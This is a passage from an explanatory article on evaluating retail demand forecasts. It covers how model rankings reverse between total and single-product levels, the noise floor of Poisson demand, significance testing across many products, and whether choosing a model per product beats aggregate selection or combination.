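| Average of all 12 levels | 42,840 | 0.847 | 0.957 | 0.671 | 0.520 |

The winner's error was 53% lower than that of exponential smoothing on the total, but only 3% lower for a single product in a single store. About 94% of its lead in the overall score came from the 154 series above product level. Across the top 50 teams, the average improvement over exponential smoothing was 40% on the total and 3% on the three product levels.

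Success on totals did not carry over to single products. Among the top 50 teams, the winner ranked between 11th and 13th on the three product levels, and the runner-up was 48th or 49th. The team with the best forecast of total sales finished 28th overall. According to Kolassa, exponential smoothing was more accurate than all five prize-winning entries on 19.3% of the series.

### How the two findings fit together

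The M5 table shows the same reversal that Islam and Mohammed found. The seasonal naive forecast, which copies sales from the same day a week earlier, ranked eighth of the 24 benchmarks on total sales but 23rd on individual products in each store. Croston's method, which has no seasonality, had a 61% larger error than the seasonal naive forecast on total sales but a 21% smaller error on individual products in each store.

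The cancelling of random swings also explains the winners' gains on totals. In the invented example, a model with the true seasonal pattern has an error only 5% lower than the long-run average's for one customer, because most of the error is noise that no model can predict. On the total, where that noise has largely cancelled out, its error is 71% lower. Exponential smoothing is more like the long-run average, since it removes much of the noise from a single product's history but can miss patterns too faint to detect there.

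The competition's benchmarks support this explanation. The organisers tested exponential smoothing with and without information about special events and the days when shoppers could spend food benefits. The extra information cut the error on total sales by 25.5% but slightly increased the error on sales of single products in single stores.

The two studies therefore compare different things. Islam and Mohammed follow one simple method that copies old noise, which makes it less accurate on single series but hardly matters on a total. The M5 results compare a good smoothing method with global models that learn patterns shared by thousands of products, which helps most on a total. Islam and Mohammed also point out that the result at any level depends on which methods are tested. Their ranking on the market total included no global models, so second place there does not show that the company's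 forecast of the total was hard to improve.

However, noise may not fully explain why the gains on single products are small. *AME-TS* (2026) describes a pretrained model that, after further training on the M5 data, had errors 13% to 22% lower than the competition winner's on the three product levels. It was less accurate than the winner on some of the higher levels, and its overall score was only slightly better, at 0.506 against 0.520.

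### How stable are the rankings?

A ranking is useful only if it would be similar on other products or in later months. Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, tested this by repeatedly splitting the M5 item-and-store series into two random halves of 15,245 each. They ranked the leading entries on each half and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order was the same, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated.

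With the competition's own score, the average correlation was 0.56 for the top 50 teams and 0.29 for the top five. On single products in single stores, it was 0.93 for the top 50. The correlation was lower for the levels combined than for any single level, which suggests that different teams do well at different levels. A plain average of RMSSE over all 42,840 series gave a correlation of 0.99, but the totals have almost no influence on that average.

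Rankings were less stable over time. The correlation between rankings in the first and last fourteen days of the test period was −0.14 for the overall score, 0.24 for total sales and 0.74 for individual products in individual stores. Some of the change may reflect how well the methods forecast at longer range, since the last fourteen days were further ahead.

Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, tested five models over five successive 28-day periods. Two were global LightGBM models of the kind most leading teams used, which add up forecasts for single items to get the totals. One of these two had the lowest error for individual products in individual stores in all five periods. On total sales, each model's rank in this pair ranged from first to last across the periods. The winning team's combination of models had an error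 of 0.201 on total sales in the final test period but 0.540 in the period before it.

Ma and Fildes trace these swings to errors that products share. If $e_i$ is the forecast error on product $i$, and the forecasts are right on average, the expected squared error of the total is

$$\mathrm{E}\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_i e_i\big)^2\Big] = \sum_i \mathrm{E}[e_i^2] + 2\sum_{i<j} \mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j)$$

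Training reduces the errors on single products but doesn't account for how those errors move together. Bad weather, for example, can make a model's forecasts too high for thousands of products at once. Each error may be small, but they add up in the total because they don't cancel. These shared errors changed from one period to the next, and a model's rank on the total changed with them.

Rankings of pretrained models can be just as unreliable. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) calculated the smallest difference in accuracy that public leaderboards can detect. On three of them, including *fev-bench*, that difference was 3.6 to 19 times the gap between neighbouring entries.

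In Islam and Mohammed's result, the method's 23rd place per customer is therefore much firmer evidence than its second place on the total. The exact size of the drop in rank is uncertain, but there is little doubt that the method is weak on single customers.

### How widely the reversal applies

Only one company has tested all 25 forecasts, on private data that other researchers cannot check. The M5 and tourism tests used seven simple methods, plus five pretrained models on M5, so they confirm the reversal but not the ranking of the leading methods. M5 also covers only one retailer, Walmart. Kolassa suspects exponential smoothing does unusually well there because Walmart relies little on promotions. At a retailer with frequent promotions, models that use promotion plans could gain more on single products than the M5 winners did.

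Other studies also find that the best method changes with the level. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) reports that no method was best at every level from the whole market down to single types of car. *End-to-end probabilistic hierarchical forecasting of large hierarchies via probabilistic top-down* (2026) scores forecasts of the whole range of possible demand. Of the six methods it compares, HINT was the best on two of the three product levels of M5 but did worse on the higher levels. On data from Favorita, a grocery chain, HINT came last overall and was also poor on single products. A ranking for single products at one retailer may therefore not hold at another.

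Islam and Mohammed used simulated data to see when the reversal appears. As they made the individual series more volatile, the company-style method fell from first to last on single series but stayed first or second on the total in 44 of 45 simulated data sets. When they made the series far more volatile still, the swings no longer cancelled out, the total became irregular too and the reversal began to fade. They also tried two designs for a statistic that would predict the size of the reversal before running a full comparison, but both failed tests they had specified in advance. A company therefore still has to score the candidate models on its own single products to find out how large the reversal is.

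## How can failures on single products be found and told apart from noise?

A few numbers besides the mean ratio of a model's error to the baseline's measure how often and how badly the model fails. Here they are for the five-product example, in which model A had the lower WAPE.

| Summary over the five products | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio to the baseline's error | 1.14 | 0.76 |
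| Median ratio | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Highest ratio | 1.80 | 0.92 |
| Failure share | 60% | 0% |
| Share of demand in failing products | 7% | 0% |
| Products with a WAPE under 25% | 2 | 2 |

The failure share is the proportion of products on which a model fails. For model A, it is three out of five. Practitioners call this kind of comparison forecast value added, which scores every step of a forecasting process, including manual adjustments, against a naive forecast.

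With thousands of products, the highest ratio may come from one odd series. A quantile, such as the ratio that 90% of products stay below, is more useful. The mean ratio over the worst 10% of products shows how bad the errors are beyond that point.

Even models with the lowest average error can have a high failure share. In the per-customer test by Islam and Mohammed, DeepAR had the lowest average error but failed to beat the company's own method, a weak baseline, in 25% of the cases it could forecast. A case is one customer on one test date. The lowest failure share was FlowState's, at 24%.

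### Counting products under an error limit

A planner may care less about the baseline than about whether a forecast is good enough to use. *AR-MDN* (Mukherjee, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) compared a neural network with the earlier tree-based model at Flipkart, an Indian online retailer, and counted the products whose average percentage error stayed under 30%. Flipkart had chosen this limit and considered forecasts below it reliable enough for reordering stock automatically.

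| | Neural network | Tree-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Products under 30%, one week ahead | 69% | 64% |
| Products under 30%, four weeks ahead | 61% | 52% |
| WAPE, one week ahead | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| WAPE, four weeks ahead | 36.9% | 44.4% |

One week ahead, the neural network's WAPE was just under the limit, but 31% of products exceeded it. Results also need to be split by horizon, because the table shows that the gap between the models roughly doubles from one week to four. They need to be split by test period too, because the neural network's one-week WAPE ranged from 22.9% to 32.0% over three periods, a wider spread than the average gap between the two models.

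A useless forecast can also stay under an error limit. Forouhesh (2026), in *Contextual Deconvolution for Variance-Stable Demand Sensing*, compared a new method with ten existing ones on samples of M5 item-and-store series. The existing methods had similar median WAPEs, from 111% to 128%, but the share of series with a WAPE above 200% ranged from 10% to 21%. For the new method, that share was 0.8%. But its median WAPE was 101%, and a forecast of zero would score 100% on every series with any sales. The new method also had a higher RMSSE than most of the existing methods. In a simulation of daily ordering, its stockout cost was about 2.9 times that of tuned gradient-boosted trees. Much of its apparent reliability may therefore come from forecasting too little when demand peaks.

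### Rankings on hard series and in the worst cases

The broadest comparison of this kind is *ModelRadar* (Cerqueira, Roque and Soares, 2025), which tested 24 methods on 75,797 monthly and quarterly series from four public collections. Many of the series are not product demand. It measured error with SMAPE, which divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. For each method, it calculated the mean error over all series and over the 10% of series where that method did worst. It also counted how often each method won, drew or lost against the leader, treating a difference of less than 10% as a draw.

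The neural model N-HiTS had the lowest mean error, followed by automatically selected exponential smoothing (AutoETS). In the worst 10% of cases, N-HiTS still led, but AutoETS dropped well down the ranking and LightGBM rose from a poor overall position to second. In series-by-series comparisons, AutoETS won about as often as N-HiTS, and many comparisons were draws. AutoETS had a higher mean error because its errors were larger on its worst series, which a company would have missed by only counting wins.

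The ranking changed again on hard series, which Cerqueira and colleagues define as the 10% of series where the seasonal naive forecast had its largest errors. Simple exponential smoothing had the lowest mean error there, followed by AutoETS and Theta, another classical method. N-HiTS was still best in the worst 10% of these hard cases. The ranking also depended on the forecast horizon. AutoETS and Theta were the most accurate one step ahead, while N-HiTS was the most accurate at the longest horizon.

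These results have two limitations. Each series has only one test period, of four quarters or twelve months, so a method's worst 10% includes series on which it was merely unlucky. The same period also determines which series count as hard. If last year's value happened to be a poor predictor in that period, the seasonal naive forecast does badly and the series counts as hard. This favors methods that rely less on last year's value, such as simple exponential smoothing. Choosing the hard series from an earlier period would avoid this.

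### The noise floor

A large error is not proof of a bad model, because some demand is random and no model can predict it. Suppose many customers visit a shop, each has the same small chance of buying a product, and nobody buys two. Daily sales then follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. Even a forecaster who knew the mean μ exactly would make errors. If μ is a whole number, the forecast with the lowest expected absolute error is μ itself, and its expected error as a share of demand is

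$$\frac{\mathrm{E}|y-\mu|}{\mu} = \frac{2\,e^{-\mu}\mu^{\mu}}{\mu!} \approx \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{\mu}}$$

This is the noise floor, the lowest relative error that any model can expect to achieve on such a product.

| Mean demand per period | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise floor | 100% | 74% | 54% | 25% | 8% | 2.5% |

When demand averages 0.5 units, a forecast of zero gives the lowest expected absolute error, and that error equals 100% of demand. No model could be expected to meet Flipkart's 30% limit for a product with Poisson demand averaging less than about seven units a week.

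In *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (2022), Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues at the forecasting company Blue Yonder show how easily this effect misleads people. From the M5 sales, they built artificial forecasts that were equally good for every department, because actual sales varied around them exactly as a Poisson distribution predicts. The WAPE was still 37% for one food department, 50% for a household department and 77% for a hobby department. By MAE the order was reversed and the food department looked worst, but both orders came entirely from how fast the products sell.

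They found the same pattern in real forecasts for the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, covering more than 250 million combinations of product, shop and day. The WAPE was 37% for fresh food and 75% for non-food products. Among products with similar forecasts, forecast quality differed little between the two groups.

One way to tell failures from noise is to group forecasts by predicted value and compare each group's error with the noise floor for that value. The groups must be based on the forecast because grouping by actual sales would put together products that happened to have a good day, and they would all look under-forecast. This comparison can reverse the ranking of departments by WAPE. A LightGBM model had a WAPE of 57% on food and 66% on household products, but the household forecasts were closer to the best possible.

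The same calculation changes how the five-product example looks, if we assume that demand for each product is Poisson.

| Product | Noise floor | WAPE of A | WAPE of B | A ÷ floor | B ÷ floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 2.5% | 8% | 12% | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Bread | 4.0% | 10% | 12% | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Honey | 11.3% | 60% | 30% | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Candles | 12.6% | 70% | 35% | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Corkscrews | 25.0% | 90% | 40% | 3.6 | 1.6 |

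B has its highest relative error on corkscrews, but it also comes closest to the floor there. Its largest avoidable error is on milk.

Real demand is never exactly Poisson. At Sainsbury's, customers buy about one item in eight together with another of the same kind, which makes sales more variable and raises the true floor. For bathroom tiles, which people buy by the boxful, the Poisson floor is far too low. Stockouts make sales less variable because sales cannot exceed the stock on the shelf, so a model can appear to beat the floor. An error close to the floor is therefore good evidence that the model has little room to improve, while an error far above it may mean either that the model is bad or that demand is harder to predict than the Poisson distribution implies.

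Comparing a model with a baseline on the same product avoids much of this problem because both are subject to the same noise. But noise also limits how much a model can improve on the baseline. When demand varies around a steady mean, a naive forecast repeats past noise, so its expected error is about √2 times that of a perfect forecast. Even a perfect model's error would therefore be about 0.7 times the naive forecast's, and a ratio of 0.8 would be very good.

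### How often chance looks like failure

Suppose a model has an expected MAE of 9 on each of 1,000 products and the baseline has one of 10, so the model is truly better on every product. The monthly difference between their absolute errors has a standard deviation of 5.6. Over six independent test months, the average difference has a standard error of 5.6/√6, or about 2.3 units. Because the true advantage is only 1 unit, the model will falsely appear to fail against the baseline on about 330 products. With twelve test months, the number would still be about 270.

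Repeating the count on different months is a simple way to check whether the failures are chance. If they all were, a product that failed in the first six months would be no more likely than any other to fail in the next six, so only about 110 products would fail both times. If the model were really much worse on 330 products, most of them would fail both times.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

The standard test for whether one forecast is more accurate than another is the one Diebold and Mariano published in 1995. For each test period, the tester subtracts the baseline's error from the model's. With absolute errors, the difference in period $t$ is

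$$d_t = |e_t^{\text{model}}| - |e_t^{\text{baseline}}|$$

The tester then averages the $n$ differences and divides by the standard error of that average:

$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\gamma_k\right)}}$$

Here $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, $\gamma_k$ is their covariance with the differences $k$ periods earlier, and $h$ is how many periods ahead the forecasts reach. The formula includes covariances because forecasts made several periods ahead overlap, so a surprise in March affects the errors of both the forecast made in January and the one made in February. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, DM is close to a standard normal variable in large samples, and a value beyond ±1.96 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. For small samples, a later correction shrinks the statistic and uses the wider t distribution.

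One product from the example above has twelve one-month-ahead forecasts, with these differences: −9, 4, −3, 7, −8, 2, −6, 5, −7, 6, 1 and −4. Their mean is −1, so the model was 1 unit better on average. Their variance is 31.2, so the standard error is √(31.2/12), or 1.61. The DM statistic is −0.62, or −0.59 after the small-sample correction, and the p-value is about 0.56. If the two forecasts were equally good, more than half of all such tests would show a difference at least this large.

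The test has little power here, so it rarely detects a real difference. The tester would need about 244 months (20 years) of forecasts for one product to have an 80% chance of detecting this 10% improvement. A non-significant result therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the model fails on that product.

A significant result on a short series isn't fully reliable either. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* that variance estimates tend to be too low when errors depend on one another over time, especially in small samples, and this makes the test statistic too large. In their example with forecasts of the American economy, allowing for this dependence roughly doubled the width of the confidence intervals.

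### Thousands of tests at once

Running the test on every product also produces false alarms. If a company tests 10,000 products on which the model and the baseline are equally good, about 500 will show a significant difference at the 5% level. On about 250 of those, the model will seem to fail even though it is no worse than the baseline.

One solution is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the products on the list. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the tester sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

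$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where $q$ is the share of false alarms that the company will accept. The products with the $k$ smallest p-values go on the list. Say five products have p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30, and $q$ is 5%. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three products go on the list. Without the procedure, the fourth would have gone on too.

Pohle and colleagues recommend a stricter approach, in which the confidence intervals must all contain their true values together with a chosen probability. For 1,000 products, the simplest version (a Bonferroni correction) makes each interval about twice as wide as for a single product. The approach suits a comparison over a few horizons or regions better than one over a whole catalogue.

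Neither method adds information, so with a dozen test periods per product, both will usually produce a short list that misses most of the real failures.

### Pooling errors across products

Pooling the errors of many products can give a test more statistical power. Using the Diebold–Mariano test, Islam and Mohammed found no method better than the company's own on the market total, with 126 errors per method, but found 19 better methods on single customers, with 66,068 errors per method. The same contrast appeared on M5, with 120 errors for total sales and about 1.4 million for single items in single stores.

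They attribute the contrast to the amount of error pooled. If errors were independent, going from 126 to 66,068 would let the test detect differences about 23 times smaller. But the level of aggregation also changed. The company-style method ranked first on M5's total sales, so more data would probably not have shown another method to be better there.

In a pool this large, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters more than its p-value. Its direction can also depend on the error measure. LightGBM had a lower average RMSSE than the company's method (0.908 against 1.090) and beat it in 65% of cases, but it was significantly worse in the pooled test, which used absolute errors. A pooled result is also an average, so it can hide individual failures. DeepAR was significantly better than the company's method overall but failed to beat it in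 a quarter of cases.

Pooled errors are also less informative than their number suggests, because products share the same shocks. If the differences in error on any two of $m$ products have a correlation of ρ, the products carry as much information as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 1,000 products and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 20. The 19 methods that beat the company's own did so by enough to stay significant when Islam and Mohammed tested only 25 monthly averages. Where the margins are smaller, that check could easily change the result.

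### Comparing average ranks

To compare many models, testers often rank them on each product and average the ranks, so that a few huge errors don't decide the result. In the five-product example, A ranks first on two products and last on three, for an average rank of 2.2. B averages 1.4 and the baseline 2.4.

The Friedman test asks whether such average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. For $k$ models with average ranks $R_j$ on $N$ products, the statistic is

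$$\chi^2 = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right)$$

It is 2.8 in the example, with a p-value of about 0.25, so five products are too few to show any difference. If the Friedman test does find a difference, the Nemenyi test shows which models differ. Two models are significantly different if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference

$$\text{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

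where $q$ depends on the number of models and the significance level. For three models at the 5% level, $q$ is 2.34. The critical difference is 1.48 with five products and 0.10 with 1,000.

Islam and Mohammed compared 25 forecasts on 10,341 complete cases, which gives a critical difference of 0.37 between average ranks. IMAPA, the method for intermittent demand, had the best average rank, 10.33, but was only fifth by average RMSSE. Four other methods, including DeepAR, had average ranks within 0.37 of IMAPA's, so the differences among the top five were not statistically significant.

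The formula assumes that the cases are independent, but one customer could appear in up to eight of them. When the researchers kept one random test date per customer, the critical difference rose to 0.92, which would extend the leading group to seven methods. The order of the methods hardly changed. This correction is incomplete, because the same shock can still affect different customers in the same month.

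### Win rates and resampling

Some recent benchmarks instead report win rates with confidence intervals. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which one model has a lower error than another, with a tie counting as half a win. According to *fev-bench*, ranking models by average win rate gives the same order as ranking them by average rank. But a win rate with an interval shows how large a difference is and how certain it is, while the Nemenyi test shows only whether the difference is significant and often misses real differences.

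*fev-bench* calculates its intervals with a bootstrap. The researchers repeated the following step 1,000 times: they drew 100 tasks at random from the benchmark's 100, with repeats allowed, and recalculated every win rate. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The pretrained model Chronos-2 was clearly ahead of every other model, but the results did not show which of the next two, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, was better. Each task is a whole data set, though, so a model can win a task and still fail on many of the series in it.

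A company can apply the same method to its own products, with some care when there are few of them. In the example, B beat the baseline on all five products. Every resample therefore contains only wins, and the bootstrap interval for the failure share runs from 0% to 0%. An exact binomial interval, which treats the products as a random sample, runs from 0% to 52%.

Forecasts for the same product on neighbouring dates resemble one another, so resampling them one at a time makes the interval too narrow. *Dynamics-Aware Weighting for Deep Learning Forecasts of Chaotic Systems* (2026) deals with the same problem outside demand forecasting by resampling whole trajectories instead of the windows within them. For demand data, the tester can resample whole products, each with all its test dates, to see how much the result depends on which products the test included, or whole periods, each with all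 its products, to see how much it depends on when the test took place.

Iyer and Dabbeeru resampled both items and test periods in their retail comparison. They tested LightGBM, a neural "world model" that updates an internal state for each item as planned prices and promotions change, and the plain average of the two forecasts. When they resampled items, the averaged forecast was clearly more accurate than LightGBM in 106 of 240 comparisons, clearly less accurate in 18, and not clearly different in the other 116. Each data set had only four to six test periods, so resampling periods had little statistical power. Neighbouring periods also share most of their training data, so the confidence intervals from resampling periods are probably too narrow. The evidence is therefore stronger for other products in the same months than for later months.

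They also scored groups of products separately, which gives more data than a single product and more detail than an overall average. LightGBM was clearly more accurate than the world model on fast sellers in six of nine data sets, and on heavily promoted products in six. On products with less than 26 weeks of history, the world model was clearly more accurate in six data sets and LightGBM in one. A company that chose LightGBM for its accuracy on fast sellers could therefore get less accurate forecasts for its newest products.

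## Does choosing a separate model for each product work better?

If one model is best for fast sellers and another for new products, a company could use both. With individual selection, the company goes further and chooses a model separately for each product. Besides individual and aggregate selection, a third option is combination, which means averaging the forecasts of several models instead of choosing one.

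*Evaluation of Aggregate and Individual Forecast Method Selection Rules* (Fildes, 1989) compared aggregate and individual selection on 263 series from a single organisation. The two were about equally accurate for short-range forecasts. For longer-range forecasts, individual selection did better, and the results of aggregate selection depended too much on which series and dates were in the test. When the single method was chosen using many series and many dates, aggregate selection was about as accurate as individual selection and simpler to run. Fildes concluded that individual selection had potential that was hard to realise. However, the data suited aggregate selection, because they were telecoms series with a trend and no seasonality, and one of the methods was designed for that pattern.

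### How often a test picks the wrong model

The noise that makes failures hard to detect on single products also makes it hard to choose a model for each one. Suppose one model's loss on a product, such as its scaled absolute error, is 0.05 lower per period on average than another's. The difference varies from period to period with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the differences are independent and normally distributed, the probability that the worse model looks better after $n$ periods is

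$$P(\text{wrong pick}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{0.05\sqrt{n}}{0.5}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The result is 36% after 12 periods and 24% after 52. A coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time, so a year of monthly data is only a modest improvement on guessing.

Picking the wrong model increases the error by no more than the difference between the two models' errors, so the expected regret is that difference multiplied by the probability of a wrong pick.

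| True difference in loss | Wrong picks, 12 periods | Expected regret | Wrong picks, 52 periods | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 44% | 0.009 | 39% | 0.008 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 0.018 | 24% | 0.012 |
| 0.10 | 24% | 0.024 | 7% | 0.007 |
| 0.30 | 2% | 0.006 | 0% | 0.000 |

Choosing the wrong model for a product is most common when the models are almost equally accurate, and then the mistake does little harm. Wrong choices do the most harm when the difference in accuracy is moderate, large enough to matter but too small to detect reliably.

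The same calculation shows when individual selection gives a lower average loss than aggregate selection. Suppose that on each product one of the two models is better by 0.05, but the better model varies by product. With thousands of products, aggregate selection will almost certainly pick the model that is better on most of them, which is the wrong model for the rest. Individual selection after 12 periods will pick the wrong model for 36% of products, so it has the lower average loss only if aggregate selection is wrong for more than 36%. With 52 periods, the threshold falls to 24%.

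Real cases are usually less favourable to individual selection than this one. Overlapping forecasts contain less information than independent ones, and with more than two candidates, a mediocre model is more likely to come first by luck.

### Twelve methods on 998 monthly series

Fildes and Petropoulos compared all three approaches on 998 monthly series from the M3 forecasting competition, which cover business, economic and demographic data rather than only product sales. They used 12 methods, including the naive forecast, several forms of exponential smoothing, Theta and ARIMA (a family of models that forecast from past values and past errors). Each method forecast the next 18 months from 61 successive origins. They tested the approaches on the last 19 origins, choosing a method again at each one using only the data available by then.

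The best single method had a median percentage error of 7.3%. Choosing the best method for each series in hindsight would have lowered this to 5.3%. In the subgroups examined, choosing this way would have cut the error by 25% to 30%.

They tried four selection rules to see how much of this gain was possible without hindsight. They ran each rule on all 4,083 possible pools of two or more of the 12 methods. The table shows how often individual selection had a lower median error than each alternative, averaged over all the pools.

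| Rule for choosing a method for each series | Beat aggregate selection | Beat combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Best fit to the history, one month ahead | 20% of pools | 35% of pools |
| 2. Lowest past forecast error, one month ahead | 61% | 80% |
| 3. Lowest past forecast error at the horizon needed | 54% | 88% |
| 4. Lowest past forecast error averaged over all 18 horizons | 94% | 96% |

Choosing by fit did badly, as expected, because a flexible method can fit noise. Rule 4 did best. One likely reason is that it averages over 18 horizons, so the choice is based on more errors, although errors from overlapping forecasts are far from independent.

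A figure like 94% is a share of the pools of methods, not of the products. The pools overlap heavily because each method belongs to about half of them, so a small advantage on the same 998 series can appear in many pools. The advantage was small, with typical errors of 7.2% for individual selection with Rule 4, 7.4% for aggregate selection and 7.6% for combination. Individual selection achieved only about a tenth of the improvement that would have been possible with hindsight.

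### When individual selection gains

Fildes and Petropoulos also grouped the series in two ways, using only data from before the test. First, they separated series by whether Theta, one of the strongest methods overall, ranked among the top three. Second, they measured how stable the ranking of the 12 methods was from one origin to the next, and classed the quarter of series with the steadiest rankings as stable.

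| Series | Number | Aggregate | Combination | Individual (Rule 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta in the top three | 428 | 7.9% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Theta not in the top three | 570 | 7.1% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| Stable rankings | 249 | 5.4% | 5.9% | 5.4% |
| Less stable rankings | 749 | 8.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Naive forecast hard to beat | 304 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Not seasonal | 390 | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.6% |

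They conclude that individual selection is worthwhile when no method dominates and when rankings are stable. The typical errors clearly show the effect of the first condition. Individual selection gained nothing over aggregate selection where Theta was strong, and gained 0.3 points elsewhere.

The evidence that stable rankings help individual selection is more mixed. With Rule 4, individual selection beat aggregate selection in about 71% of pools whether or not the rankings were stable. Stability mattered much more in the comparison with combination, which individual selection beat in 83% of pools on stable series but only 50% on the others. This makes sense, because averaging avoids relying on one method, and relying on one method is less risky when the same method keeps performing best. The three weaker rules also did better against aggregate selection on stable series.

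Fildes and Petropoulos then tried the approaches on 251 products from a British supplier of household and personal care goods, and the order changed. Combination had a median error of 27.8%, individual selection 29.3% and aggregate selection 31.4%. One fixed method, a damped form of exponential smoothing, had 30.1%.

Each product had only 40 months of history, so the researchers had to choose methods based on 12 or 13 past origins. Wrong picks are frequent with about that many origins, according to the calculation above. The test was also small, with two origins a month apart and forecasts for three months, so it is weak evidence of how large the differences would be in another year. But short histories are normal for products, so the company data are closer to everyday practice in this respect than the 998 long series.

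### Missing the best model at little cost

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, tested how often a company would find the best model if it had much more data. They used 3,111 series and 50 candidate models, choosing a model on the first 70% of each series and checking which was actually best on the last 30%. They repeated this with ten ways of estimating a model's error, including the rolling-origin test and various forms of cross-validation, in which different parts of the history are used in turn as test data.

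The chosen model was the best of the 50 in only 7% to 10% of cases, depending on how the error was estimated. Choosing at random would have found the best model 2% of the time. Yet the chosen model's error was typically only 0.28% to 0.58% higher than the best model's.

Both results can be true because many of the candidates were almost equally good. The 50 models came from just 11 algorithms with different settings. If ten models, including the best, had errors within 0.3% of the lowest, a company that picked one of the ten at random would find the best only 10% of the time, but its error would never be more than 0.3% above the lowest. Individual selection should therefore be judged by its regret, which is how much the chosen model's error exceeds the best model's, rather than by how often it finds the best model.

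The low regret figure is a median, although Cerqueira and colleagues call it an average, and on some series the loss was large however they estimated the error. Most of the series were daily, with more than 1,000 observations, and the models forecast only one day ahead. The median loss rose to between 1.2% and 2.3% on the 371 series with fewer than 1,000 observations, and three years of monthly sales would provide only 36 observations.

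The highest loss in each range came from judging the models on a single held-back stretch of data. Repeating the test on several stretches cut the median loss across all series from 0.58% to between 0.28% and 0.36%. For a company with short histories, testing on more stretches probably helps more than using a more sophisticated method to estimate the error.

### A selection rule replayed on past data

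Islam and Mohammed measured how much individual selection helped in a system that the company Field Nation uses. Each month, the software scores every candidate method on the customer's past test dates. It drops methods that could forecast on fewer than half of those dates or whose forecasts were consistently too high or too low. It then averages the forecasts of the three methods with the lowest mean RMSSE among those left. The rule therefore mixes individual selection and combination.

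The researchers tested the rule on past data, using only what the company would have known at the time. The rule needs at least three earlier test dates, so they could score it on 5,832 of the 11,516 combinations of customer and date. They compared it with the company's old method and with the best choice in hindsight.

| Forecast | Mean RMSSE | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Company's old method everywhere | 0.946 | 0% |
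| DeepAR everywhere | about 0.735 | 52% |
| Best method that could forecast every customer | about 0.727 | 54% |
| Selection rule | 0.724 | 55% |
| Hindsight best | 0.540 | 100% |

The rule beat the old method in 77% of cases and closed 55% of the gap between that method and the best choice in hindsight (49% by MASE). But a single strong model used for every customer closed 52% to 54% of the gap, so nearly all of the improvement came from abandoning the old method, which ranked 23rd of 25, and choosing a model for each customer added almost nothing on average.

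That comparison slightly favors the single models, because the researchers picked them from the final ranking, which includes the dates on which the models were scored. A company choosing one model in advance might have done a little worse. The rule also did better than DeepAR in every demand class except lumpy, where DeepAR was the best method.

On the M5 data, with seven simple methods, the same rule closed 65% of the gap, or 61% when the researchers spaced the test dates so that the forecasts did not overlap. They do not report how much of the gap a single method would have closed. The baseline was the worst of the seven methods on single products, so we again expect much of the gain to come from replacing it.

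The first run of this analysis gave the opposite result, with the rule much worse than the old method. Islam and Mohammed traced this to a scaling mistake. They had divided the errors of the rule's averaged forecasts by the mean absolute error of the seasonal naive forecast, but divided those of the single methods by its root mean squared error. The mean absolute error is never larger than the root mean squared error, so the rule's scores came out too high. Anyone who compares a selection rule or an average with single models can make the same mistake, and the wrong answer may look plausible.

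### The hindsight best is partly lucky

Much of the 45% gap remaining after selection may be impossible to close with a better rule, because a model can turn out to be the best in hindsight through luck.

Suppose 24 models each have an expected RMSSE of 0.80 on a product, and an old baseline has 1.00. Each model's measured error varies independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The lowest of 24 such errors is on average 1.95 standard deviations below the mean, so the model that looks best in hindsight has an error of about 0.605, which is 0.395 below the baseline. On average, any of the 24 models closes 0.20 of that gap, or 51%, and no selection rule can close more because the models are equally good.

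These numbers are invented, but they are close enough to Islam and Mohammed's results to suggest that their rule may have achieved most of what was possible. With six candidate models instead of 24, the luckiest is only 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, and the same calculation gives 61%. The rule's higher score on M5 could therefore be due to the smaller number of models rather than better selection.

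In practice, different models' errors on the same product tend to move together, which reduces the effect of luck, and some models really are better than others. To estimate how much of the best model's lead is real, a company can pick the model with the lowest error for each product in half of the test periods, then measure its error in the other half. If the lead disappears in the other half, it was due to luck.

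Luck also helps explain why the gain from choosing each series' model in hindsight was 25% to 30% in Fildes and Petropoulos's study but less than 1% in Cerqueira and colleagues' study. Cerqueira and colleagues compared models over hundreds of days on most series, so luck largely averaged out. Fildes and Petropoulos had only 19 overlapping sets of forecasts for each series. The forecasting methods they compared also differed more from one another, since some ignored seasonality.

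### Criteria other than past error

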